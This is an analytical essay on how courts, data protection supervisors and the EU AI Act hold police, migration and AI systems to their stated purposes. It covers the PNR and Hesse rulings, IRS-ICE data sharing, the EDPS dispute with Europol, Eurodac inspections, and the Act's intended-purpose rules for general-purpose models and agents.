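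The court learned at the hearing that Hesse's police worked more narrowly than their law required, starting from a crime that had been committed or was suspected. It also noted that the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available. It still found the laws unconstitutional because it judged them by what they permitted. A legislature therefore cannot rely on the present limits of software, or on police restraint, to limit a broad power.

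Lawmakers can avoid the high threshold by limiting the tool's data and methods so that it finds only what officers could realistically find by hand. Purpose limitation alone may then be enough.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once. It let Hesse continue until 30 September 2023 under conditions it set. Police needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious offence, and had to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone taps, undercover officers and similarly intrusive methods.

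Hesse's parliament rewrote the provision that summer. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported that Bavaria's interior minister promised on the day of the judgment to follow it in the law for a planned police analysis system. The Bavarian parliament passed such a law in 2024. The ruling led states to write conditions for automated police analysis but did not stop more states from adopting it.

### Passenger data and self-learning systems

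Airlines keep a record of each booking, with the passenger's name, route, seat, luggage, contact details and means of payment. A 2016 EU directive requires them to send these passenger name records to a special unit in each member state. Before the flight, the unit's software compares every passenger with databases and risk criteria to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the court sent ten questions to the Court of Justice.

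In June 2022 the Court of Justice, in case C-817/19, upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), member states have to respect these limits:

- **Purpose.** They may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime that has an objective link with air travel, and may not add other purposes. Crimes that count as ordinary in a country's own justice system are excluded, even if they appear on the directive's list.
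- **Storage.** After six months they may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk. Keeping everyone's data for five years is unlawful.
- **Later searches.** Police need new, objective grounds, and a court or independent authority must normally approve the request first.
- **Flights within the EU.** A state may cover all of them only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise it has to select particular routes or airports for which it has specific indications.

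The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities and the EDPS, explains the objective link between a crime and air travel in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The link is direct when someone smuggles drugs on a flight, and indirect when someone uses a flight to prepare a serious crime or escape prosecution. Police must support the link with facts, not a hunch.

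The Court also barred self-learning systems that could change the risk criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Read literally, this ban does not cover a model that engineers train once, check and then freeze. But passengers must be able to understand the criteria and the programs well enough to decide whether to sue, and a judge must be able to examine both. An agency would probably struggle to explain a large neural network to that standard. The Court also noted a fairly substantial number of false positives in 2018 and 2019, and held that the system's value depended essentially on staff checking each match properly.

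Compliance has been slow. The Court did not change the directive's wording, so each state had to work out the new limits from the judgment and amend its own law. According to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*, a Commission official told members of the European Parliament after the ruling that states were progressing at different speeds and that the Commission did not intend to open infringement cases for the time being. In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board still found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" (*EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive*, 2025). The board reissued its guidance in July 2026 but changed only a footnote, and it does not seem to have published a newer assessment. Belgium prepared a replacement law based on a rather flexible reading of the Court's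 conditions.

EU lawmakers responded more fully by agreeing in March 2024 on two regulations about the passport and flight details that airlines collect from passengers. One sets criteria that match the judgment for selecting flights within the EU. The regulations prevail over the directive where they overlap with it.

Even a state that complies fully may change little. The European Data Protection Board accepts that in a small country with few airports, a proper selection could cover practically all of the country's flights within the EU. The authorities would still have to assess the flights individually and, as a rule, review their choice at least every six months.

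### American tax records

The United States has no general rule like the GDPR's, but a statute restricts the sharing of tax records. After Watergate exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies unless they met stringent conditions. One exception, section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code, covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The investigating agency must ask in writing and give the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS may release the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation.

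In 2025 the IRS agreed to handle requests from the immigration agency ICE, which asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, about 90% of them after matching a name and taxpayer number without checking the address that ICE had supplied. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postcode, and some entries read "Unknown Address". One ICE employee received all the results.

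The address requirement means an agency must know something about a particular person before it asks. Without it, ICE could send a list of names and use the tax register to find out where those people lived. The requirement about officials has a similar effect, since one employee could not have been personally investigating 47,000 people.

Three lawsuits followed.

| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | Position in early December 2026 |
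|---|---|---|
| Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent | The agreement between the agencies | The federal appeals court in Washington declined to restrict it on 24 February 2026 |
| Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS | The IRS's procedure for matching and releasing records | A judge blocked it on 21 November 2025, and the same appeals court upheld the order on 8 September 2026 |
| Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent | The sharing, and ICE's use of the addresses | A judge in Massachusetts barred their use on 5 February 2026; an appeals court heard the government's appeal on 7 October and does not seem to have decided it |

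The two rulings from Washington are consistent. In February the judges found that the statute allows the IRS to release addresses in response to a proper request, and that the agreement merely restated the agencies' existing duties. They refused to add a ban on large-scale requests that Congress had not written. In September another panel examined the procedure the IRS had actually used, which neither required a real address nor limited who received the results. When the government complained that the order hindered law enforcement, Judge Cornelia Pillard replied, "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). According to Law & Crime, the opinion adds that investigations that break the statute serve no legitimate government interest.

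The Massachusetts order matters most to people whose addresses ICE already has. In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (Talwani, 2026), the judge barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or relying on those addresses. The government argues on appeal that the law authorises the sharing and that the plaintiffs lack standing to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the appeal judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could open nearly anyone's tax returns to it.

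Both injunctions appear to remain in force. The IRS may still answer requests that strictly comply with the statute, and Congress could amend the statute to loosen its conditions.

### Why cases about the border databases are rare

Neither police access to Eurodac nor the 2019 interoperability regulations has led to a landmark judgment of this kind. Vavoula criticised the Eurodac rules in detail in 2024 without discussing any court ruling on police access, though a national court may have decided a little-noticed case.

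EU procedure is part of the reason that the border databases are harder to challenge in court than the passenger directive. The Ligue des droits humains could sue in Belgium because the directive needed a Belgian law, which the Constitutional Court could annul. The border databases rest on EU regulations, which apply directly, so there is usually no equivalent national law to challenge. Only the EU's own courts can annul a regulation. An individual or association can ask them to annul a legislative regulation only if it concerns that person directly and individually, and a law about millions of people almost never does. The remaining route is a dispute in a national court whose judge refers a question to the Court of Justice, as the Belgian court did. The Ligue waited nearly five years for an answer, even with a strong case.

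That route also requires someone to complain about a search, and people whose prints produced no match have no reason to suspect that police searched for them. National police have lately obtained only a few dozen Eurodac hits a year. When a hit leads to an arrest, officers can take the suspect's fingerprints again and compare them with those from the crime scene, so the defence gains little by attacking the Eurodac search.

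Vavoula notes that asylum seekers rarely ask to see, correct or delete their Eurodac data, and that trauma or more urgent worries can keep them from absorbing the information officials give them. A lawyer with a week to stop a deportation is also unlikely to spend that time on a data protection claim.

There may not yet be anyone who can bring a case about police identity checks under the interoperability rules, because the common identity repository does not seem to be in operation. Someone whose fingerprints police took in the street and checked against the repository would be a much better claimant than an association objecting to the law in general, especially if the police could not run the same check on a citizen.

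### How far judges should defer to lawmakers

Some people think that courts should leave these decisions to legislatures. Preventing crime involves guesses about risk, and elected politicians answer to the public if they guess wrongly. They can question police chiefs, compare several policies and change course, while a judge hears one case on the evidence the parties bring. Who should decide is also disputed within the EU. Forget's *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* describes the Court of Justice as a bulwark against ever wider security measures, but acknowledges that its conditions encroach on criminal procedure, primarily a national responsibility.

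This is a good argument for letting lawmakers choose the aims, and the courts largely did so. The German judges accepted automated police analysis in principle, the Court of Justice upheld the passenger directive, and the judges in Washington left the IRS-ICE agreement in place. The courts intervened over the conditions of use, such as what danger police must identify or how long a state may keep data on passengers who pose no known risk.

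Deference to lawmakers is harder to justify for those conditions. Most people in Eurodac cannot vote, so elections protect them poorly. Lawmakers' greater expertise is a reason to trust them only if they have used it, and the Commission's outdated evidence on Eurodac in 2012 suggests that they do not always do so. In the American case, respect for the legislature favoured the plaintiffs, because Congress had set the conditions and the IRS had not followed them.

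The directive's five-year retention period was no less arbitrary than the Court's six-month limit, and it applied to every passenger, including those about whom nobody had found anything suspicious. If governments have evidence that old records of such passengers help solve serious crimes, they can present it to the Court in the next case. A defender of deference can still object that judges draw arbitrary lines, since the Charter does not mention six months and the Court could not have proved that five or eight would be wrong.

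## Supervisory authorities and the dispute over Europol's data

Courts can rule on a new use of data only when somebody sues, but a data protection authority can act on its own initiative. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) can inspect an EU agency's systems, warn or reprimand it, ban a particular use of data, impose fines and refer a case to the Court of Justice, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to delete large amounts of police data, and less than six months later EU lawmakers made it legal for Europol to keep the data.

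### Unsorted data

By law, Europol may normally hold personal data only on certain categories of people connected to a criminal case: suspects and likely future offenders, their contacts and associates, victims, witnesses and informants. Somebody has to decide which category each person belongs to, and Europol has to delete the data of anyone who fits none of them.

Suppose Belgian police seize a phone in a cocaine case and send Europol a copy. It contains 800 contacts, including the owner's supplier, sister and dentist. The supplier is a suspect and the sister may be a witness, but Europol has no reason to hold the dentist's number. If it keeps the whole copy unsorted, a search in a later investigation may return the dentist's name, even though her only connection to the case is that she treated the phone's owner.

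National police usually sort the data before sending them, but they often cannot do so with very large sets. The European Commission gives the practical reason in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), an evaluation of Europol's newer powers. Analysing a single phone can take up to three days, and police may seize hundreds in one investigation. Two hundred phones would take up to 600 days of work, or about six months for a team of five. Sorting therefore depends partly on staffing, although Europol receives several hundred unsorted contributions a year and some sets are terabytes in size.

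### An order and a new law

The EDPS began an inquiry in 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020 for storing large volumes of unsorted data. Europol made some changes but did not set a time limit that satisfied the EDPS. Europol thought the law gave it three years to sort the data, while the EDPS thought it gave six months. The six-month limit in the 2016 Europol law was for deciding whether incoming data were relevant to Europol's work, but the EDPS applied it to sorting.

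In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort new data within six months of receiving it and delete whatever was still unsorted. It gave Europol a year to do the same with the data it already held.

The order bound Europol but not the Parliament and the Council, which were already negotiating a new Europol law that the Commission had proposed in December 2020. France, which chaired the Council at the time, opened the way to legalising the existing data retroactively, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol's new mandate*. National governments considered the data crucial to their investigations. The new law, Regulation 2022/991, took effect on 28 June 2022, about six months before Europol's year was up. It changed three things:

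- **Time to sort.** Europol may keep unsorted data for 18 months, or up to 36 in justified cases, but during that time it may use them only to finish sorting.
- **Ongoing investigations.** As an exception, Europol may analyse unsorted data directly when this is necessary to support a specific criminal investigation.
- **Data already held.** Transitional provisions let Europol go on processing data it had received before the law took effect, under certain conditions.

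Europol's stated purpose stayed the same, so the longer sorting period is closer to what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback than to purpose drift. The exception for investigations is closer to drift, because it lets analysts work with the dentist's number before anyone has decided whether Europol should have it.

Lawmakers had a fair case for changing the time limit. The old law was unclear, the EDPS had based its six-month limit on a rule about a different step, and setting such limits is a legislature's job. The new law also strengthened supervision by requiring Europol to consult the EDPS before starting any new type of processing, and it created a fundamental rights officer inside the agency.

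The transitional provisions are harder to defend because they removed the consequence of a breach that the supervisor had already found, without clarifying anything for the future. Lawmakers could have given Europol 18 months for new data and let the supervisor's order stand for existing data. By overriding the order, they gave Europol less reason to comply quickly with the next one.

### Four years in court

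In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the two transitional provisions, arguing that they interfered with its independence and left people uncertain about their legal position. On 6 September 2023 the court dismissed the action as inadmissible because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS, as reported in Agence Europe's *Protection of personal data*.

The EDPS appealed, and Germany, France and the Commission intervened in the case. In May 2025, *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (Campos Sánchez-Bordona, 2025) advised the Court of Justice in the EDPS's favour, concluding that it could sue because the provisions concerned it directly and individually. Such opinions do not bind the judges, who dismissed the appeal on 17 November 2026.

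The outcome depended on who may challenge an EU law. The EU treaties let member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission do so without showing that the law affects them. The EDPS does not have this right. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, reports that the judges stressed that the EDPS is not a constitutional body and has a limited mandate. The EDPS therefore had to show that the provisions directly affected its own legal position, and the Court found that it had formally lost no powers.

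That reading of the treaties is defensible, since the EDPS can still inspect Europol and issue orders under the new rules. But Alexandersson (2026) objects in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that this does not address the EDPS's complaint, which was that the law had made its earlier decision ineffective. Alexandersson also points out that the Court did not decide whether the 2022 provisions were lawful or whether Europol's continued processing respected fundamental rights.

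No court has therefore decided whether lawmakers may legalise an agency's holding of data that it had held unlawfully, which is the question that matters most for other databases. The national governments could have asked a court to decide this, but they had wanted Europol to keep the data.

### How Europol has used the new rules

In its December 2025 evaluation, the Commission reported that Europol had accepted 653 unsorted contributions from member states in 2023 and 597 in 2024, less than 1% of their contributions each year. The number was about the same as before the law changed, which is good evidence that the longer limit did not encourage police to stop sorting. Europol always finished sorting within 18 months, so it never needed the extension to 36. It used the exception for ongoing investigations once in 2024.

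These figures count contributions, and a single contribution can contain data on many people. In the EncroChat case, for example, investigators analysed millions of messages from an encrypted phone network that police had broken into. The Commission also does not break down the sorting times, so it is unclear how many contributions would have met the six-month limit. If most would have, Europol could nearly have done what the EDPS asked.

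The Commission found no evidence that the new powers had harmed fundamental rights, but said this was partly because they had been used little so far. The new fundamental rights officer had received no complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that the powers are harmless, because people like the dentist have no way of knowing that they should complain.

Supervision also takes staff time. In 2023 Europol assigned the equivalent of 25 full-time staff to it, 16 of them to work arising from the EDPS's requirements. Five member states thought that Europol was applying the data protection rules too cautiously under the EDPS's guidance, while seven said that the rules helped information flow because they built trust. Both views may be right, since a police force can want its partners to handle its data carefully and still dislike the paperwork.

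### Parallel systems

In May 2026, former Europol officials told journalists that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main computer system, avoiding data protection and IT design requirements (Statewatch, *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing*, 2026). Front-LEX, a group that brings legal cases about migration, then asked the EDPS to ban processing that breaks EU law (Computer Weekly, *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data*, 2026). The complaint was still open in September.

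The officials' account is an allegation, but even if some details are wrong, it points to a weakness in the 2022 arrangement. A limit on how long Europol keeps unsorted data protects people only if the supervisor can find the data. The EDPS inspected Europol in July 2025, focusing on its use of the Schengen Information System, face recognition, transfers abroad and exchanges with private companies. That year it also stopped following up its inspections from 2017 to 2019, partly because Europol had carried out so many of its recommendations. But an agency can carry out the recommendations it receives and still have systems that no recommendation covers.

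Oren (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures*, that the EDPS had opened a new investigation into how Europol handles sensitive personal data. Other outlets do not seem to have confirmed this.

### The proposal of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Europol law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) argues that crime has become cross-border by default, that information about it is scattered among national authorities, and that no member state alone can match criminals' use of technology. Europol would become a hub for information, operations and technology, and national police systems would systematically make their information available to it. The Commission also says that large-scale data processing, once exceptional, is now a core feature of police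 cooperation.

Six months earlier, the Commission's evaluation had found that unsorted contributions made up less than 1% of the total and that Europol had barely used its exception for investigations. The two statements can both be true, because a few contributions may hold most of the data and sorted sets can also be enormous. But the low figures are an odd basis for calling the current rules too narrow.

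Statewatch objects that the proposal treats safeguards as "administrative burdens". It reads the proposal as letting Europol collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether they are relevant. The 2022 law already allows this for unsorted data from member states, but only for sorting and within time limits. If Statewatch is right, an exception that lawmakers made for oversized data sets would become normal practice. Statewatch also fears that Europol's new role in funding and developing technology would spread experimental AI tools among police forces.

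The Commission can fairly reply that a drug network operating in six countries leaves records in six police databases, and that nobody can see the connection without combining them. This argument supports faster sharing of data about suspects, but it is a much weaker justification for keeping data on people with no known link to any crime.

Lawmakers originally scheduled the first evaluation of the 2016 Europol law for May 2022, then moved it to June 2027. EDRi (2025) wanted the Commission to complete it before considering any revision, but the Commission carried it out alongside the impact assessment for the proposed new law. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own quality control body, gave the impact assessment a "positive with reservations" verdict in its *Opinion* and noted significant remaining shortcomings.

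Neither the Parliament nor the Council seems to have adopted a position on the proposal by early December 2026.

### What people tell Frontex

Europol also receives data from the border, where Frontex interviews people whom it or national guards have intercepted, partly to learn about smuggling. For example, an officer might ask a Syrian man who has come ashore on Lesvos who steered the boat. The man may well believe that his answer affects his asylum claim, and he might name a cousin who steered for an hour. If Frontex passes the name on, the cousin may enter Europol's files as a suspected smuggler, and the border interview becomes police evidence.

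The EDPS audited these interviews in October 2022 and had serious doubts about whether Frontex was treating people fairly and about who was responsible for the data. It made 32 recommendations, some about collecting data on suspected crimes and sending that data to Europol. Its staff inspected the practice on Lesvos in 2023. In 2024 the EDPS opened a formal investigation into the data collection because Frontex had carried out the recommendations late or incompletely. It sent Frontex a preliminary assessment in 2025, and the investigation was still open at the end of that year.

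On 28 November 2025 the EDPS closed its follow-up to the audit, partly because Frontex had adopted specific rules on collecting such data and passing them to Europol. Under these rules, Frontex can still send Europol what people say about suspected crimes, so the cousin's name could reach Europol if it met the conditions.

Supervision seems to have had more effect on Frontex than on Europol. Frontex had to rewrite its procedures, and lawmakers did not approve the old ones. They may still get the chance, since the EU plans to revise the Frontex law.

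### Inspecting Eurodac

Most supervision is routine. The EDPS inspects the central databases on site at eu-LISA in Strasbourg and sends a list of recommendations. eu-LISA then reports on its progress until the EDPS is satisfied. The table uses figures from eu-LISA's *Data Protection Office Annual Work Report 2025* (2026).

| Inspection | Final report received | Recommendations | Position in December 2025 |
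|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac, SIS and VIS, October 2022 | September 2023 | 37 | 33 closed |
| SIS, December 2023 | September 2024 | 22 | 14 closed |
| VIS, December 2024 | October 2025 | 44 | eu-LISA had sent evidence on 12 |
| Eurodac, December 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | Inspection just carried out |

The 2022 inspection mainly covered IT security, security incidents, and access to the development and testing systems. Twenty-four of its recommendations concerned Eurodac, and eu-LISA had carried out 17 of these by the end of 2024. Three of the seven recommendations from a 2019 inspection were also still open. Five years is a long time to leave a data protection weakness in a fingerprint database, but the public figures do not show what the three recommendations were about, so it is unclear how much the delay matters.

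The December 2025 inspection dealt more directly with the purpose of the database. The EDPS examined how Eurodac stores records, erases them early and marks those of recognised refugees. eu-LISA handed over more than 140 documents. But the inspectors were checking compliance with the 2013 law, which had six months left to run. Its replacement ended the blocking of refugees' records, so any fault they found in that safeguard would have concerned a rule lawmakers had already decided to drop.

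The EDPS also cannot fix the largest gap in that safeguard, because it has no power over countries such as Italy that hardly ever marked refugees' records.

Complaints are unlikely to fill such gaps. In 2025 the EDPS received 133 admissible complaints, most of them from EU staff. eu-LISA's data protection officer was consulted on 39 requests from individuals about their data. Many came from people who wanted to see or delete their records in SIS, VIS or Eurodac, and eu-LISA had to treat these as inadmissible.

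### Advice before a new use begins

The EDPS may have the most influence before an agency starts a new use. In 2025 it gave Europol eight formal opinions in response to consultations. When Europol planned to search the Entry/Exit System, the EDPS recommended limiting searches to eligible categories of people, recording why each search was proportionate and having a person review every match. Europol also consulted the EDPS about software, not yet in use, that would find faces in images and blur those of children. It paused that consultation because it was unclear which rules applied to adapting the model with publicly available data.

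The EDPS also advises lawmakers, and in 2025 it responded to 145 consultations on draft laws and international agreements. Lawmakers do not have to follow its advice, and they did not follow it on police access to Eurodac or on identity checks in the street.

The Parliament and the Council also appoint the supervisor, whose five-year term began in December 2019. In 2025 they had still not settled the next appointment. The June 2026 package could affect the office more directly, because besides the new Europol law it includes amendments to the data protection regulation that gives the EDPS its powers.

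## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act and in suppliers' terms

A regulation sets out Eurodac's purposes, so courts and supervisors can compare a new use with them. Most AI systems have only a manual and sales material to describe their purpose. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, gives those documents legal weight. Suppliers also set limits in contracts and usage policies, which matter most where the Act does not apply.

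### How the Act ties duties to a purpose

The Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, and a system's use largely determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing asylum claims, choosing job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under their own name, has the most duties, and the deployer, who uses the system, has fewer.

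Three definitions in Article 3 connect these duties to a purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives their current wording. The intended purpose is the provider's stated use, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

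The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider therefore cannot properly claim that a high-risk system is accurate without specifying the purpose. The technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for the groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used.

A program's category under the EU AI Act can change when its task changes. Software that only confirms that a traveller is the person she claims to be falls outside the Act's high-risk category for biometric identification, but the same software enters that category if police use it to search a database for a face from a street camera.

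Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify this help: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also allow fines for withholding it.

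However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Any cautious company can include this restriction in its standard terms.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of systems that are already high-risk must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Police who run a face from recorded images through such a system to find a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative one whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence, which is usually a detective's aim when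 working from a shop camera still.

These rules cover shifts from a low-risk to a high-risk use and departures from a high-risk system's instructions, but not shifts between two low-risk uses. For example, if a council's rubbish-collection chatbot starts drafting letters about parking, its purpose has drifted, but Article 25 does not apply. That seems reasonable, since the Act deals with risk and does not guarantee that systems in general will keep to their purpose.

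### A document sorter that starts ranking claims

Suppose a company sells an asylum office a program that labels the documents in each case file as identity papers, medical records or interview notes. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives almost exactly this example of a system exempt from the high-risk rules. The exemption holds as long as the program neither ranks documents by importance nor leaves any out.

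The office has a backlog. A team leader believes that weak claims tend to come with few documents, so she has a colleague export the labels to a spreadsheet and list the applicants with the fewest documents first. Caseworkers handle these claims first, in a shortened procedure. The program still does only what the company sold it to do, and the ranking happens in an ordinary spreadsheet.

The European Commission's guidance suggests that this would not keep the office outside the rules. One of its examples combines a program that produces only group statistics with a simple rule engine that uses them to flag named travellers. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the combination is, because people use it to assess individuals. Under the guidance, sorting tools also lose the exemption if they determine which procedure an applicant goes through.

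The asylum office would then become the provider. It would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements). For asylum tools, the provider carries out this check itself. The software company would no longer be responsible for the system in its new use, and if its contract ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to hand over anything.

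A serious assessment would probably stop the project. The company may have shown that the program labels 99% of documents correctly, but the office is relying on a different claim, that people with few documents have weak cases. Someone who fled at night may have no papers because the danger was real. To test its claim, the office would have to compare the number of documents in each file with the final outcome after appeal, using old cases it had decided without the ranking. It could do this in a few weeks, and the Act gives it a legal reason to do so.

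The office itself has to notice that it has become a provider, but the team leader thinks she has made a spreadsheet. The company cannot see the change, applicants don't know their place in the queue, and no authority receives a notice unless the office sends one. The step can be small. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements can be exempt, but one that judges whether those differences matter is not. A caseworker could start treating heavily highlighted files as dishonest without any change to the software.

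### The dates, and the exception for the databases

None of this binds the asylum office yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The Parliament voted for the law on 16 June 2026, as the Council of the EU recorded, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

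The large EU databases already had a longer transition. Future of Life Institute's *Annex X* lists the laws this exception covers, including those on SIS, VIS, Eurodac, the EES, ETIAS, ECRIS-TCN and interoperability. Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, AI components of these systems that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The amendments changed the paragraph on other systems but not this one.

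| System | Must comply under the 2024 text | Must comply under the amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Database component in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Database component entering service from 2 August to 1 December 2027 | From the start | Probably by 2 August 2030 |
| Database component entering service from 2 December 2027 | From the start | From the start |
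| Other Annex III system for public authorities, already in service when the duties begin | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly | The same |
| Other Annex III system entering service after the duties begin | From the start (duties begin 2 August 2026) | From the start (duties begin 2 December 2027) |

The outcome in the second row seems to be accidental. Lawmakers moved the general start date but not the databases' cut-off of 2 August 2027, so a component that starts work in September 2027 appears to fall under the general transition for older systems. It would then have to comply five months earlier than one that starts in July 2027.

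The cut-off could affect when Eurodac's planned searches by face must meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and testing. If eu-LISA finished its reliability study on time and started these searches in July 2027, the software could run for more than three years before it had to comply. If eu-LISA waited until 2028, the software would have to comply from the first day. The same choice will arise for ETIAS, whose risk rules closely resemble the European Commission's examples of high-risk traveller screening, whenever it gets an opening date.

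The Act's bans on certain AI practices already apply to the databases. Anyone who evaluates one of the databases or amends its founding law must also take the Act's requirements into account, which is a much weaker obligation than meeting them. Eurodac's evaluation is due in June 2029.

The transition also gives the asylum office a reason to start ranking claims before the duties begin. If it starts in 2027, it can probably treat the result as an existing system and wait until August 2030 to comply. If it starts in 2028, the more natural reading is that it has put a new high-risk system into service and must comply at once.

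### Can a general-purpose model have a purpose?

Annex III and Article 25 work best for a program that does one job. Several writers doubt that these provisions can work for large language models, and especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

1. The Act attaches duties to the purpose that a provider states.
2. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot list what people will do with it.
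3. It must therefore state a purpose so broad that hardly any use falls outside it.
4. When such a model runs as an agent, it chooses its own steps, so whoever deploys it cannot state in advance what it will do either.
5. So nobody can bind a general-purpose model to a purpose, and rules based on purpose will not control it.

The second premise is true of the model, but Annex III classifies systems. Whoever builds a system can say precisely what it is for, as the council can with its rubbish-collection chatbot. Article 25 relies on this, because it puts the duties on whoever gives a general-purpose system a high-risk task.

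The third premise does not account for the legal burden of a broad purpose. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in 2026. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft classifies a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses in its instructions, documentation and advertising. A provider that excluded no uses would then have the heaviest duties. Another law firm, PLMJ, objects that this blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The objection has some force, because a provider that merely stays silent about asylum claims has not intended anyone to use its system to assess them. The guidelines are also not binding.

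The draft gives providers an incentive to state limits, but stating them takes little effort. One sentence ruling out high-risk uses could keep a provider's system out of the high-risk category and also release the provider from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. The word "consistently" is therefore important, because a company has not excluded recruitment if its terms forbid that use but its advertisement shows a recruiter using the system.

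The fourth premise is the hardest to answer. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a fixed intended purpose does not suit agents, because the original developer cannot foresee the steps an agent will generate. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on the tacit assumptions that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between the companies involved. All three are doubtful for an agent that one company trains, another equips with tools and a third deploys.

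An agent whose steps are unpredictable can still have a limited purpose. Osmond and Jego make this point in response to a warning by Britain's data protection regulator that people may define agents' purposes too widely. They reply that an agent is bound by its instructions and by the tools its developer connects, and that if it reads data it does not need, the developer has failed to restrict its access. A travel-booking agent may find a flight in ways nobody expected, but it cannot rank employees for dismissal if it has no access to their files. "Bound" is too strong for an agent with open web access and an email account. Still, agents' unpredictability shows only that a written purpose is not enough for them, and it remains an open question whether technical limits could make up the difference.

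### When a changed system becomes a new one

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives a more general reason to attach purposes to systems. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so somebody has to decide whether an updated system is still the same one. Ferrario proposes that it is if it keeps the function its makers designed it for, if the same commitments, such as accuracy and fairness, define proper functioning in its setting, and if it meets them to the same degree.

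On this account, a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish and one that ranks applicants for flats are two systems, even if they run on the same model, so the council's evidence about the first does not carry over to the second. This answers the argument's conclusion fairly well, since the second chatbot has its own purpose, and a regulator can hold the council to it.

Ferrario tests the idea on a hospital program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak, its provider retrains it nightly for a month, adds new fairness rules and changes how it explains its results. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy has held steady. Under Ferrario's criteria, it is a different system unless the provider had planned for such changes, because the commitments have changed.

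The test can only be as precise as the stated function. If a provider writes that its software "identifies persons", a passport check and a search for burglars have the same function under that description. Ferrario therefore recommends that providers state purposes precisely enough to test. The document sorter's provider, for example, might state that the program assigns documents in four named languages to eight categories with a given error rate, and that nobody may use its output to order cases. An inspector could check each part. Ferrario presents this approach as a conceptual aid to auditors, and nobody has yet shown that it settles real disputes.

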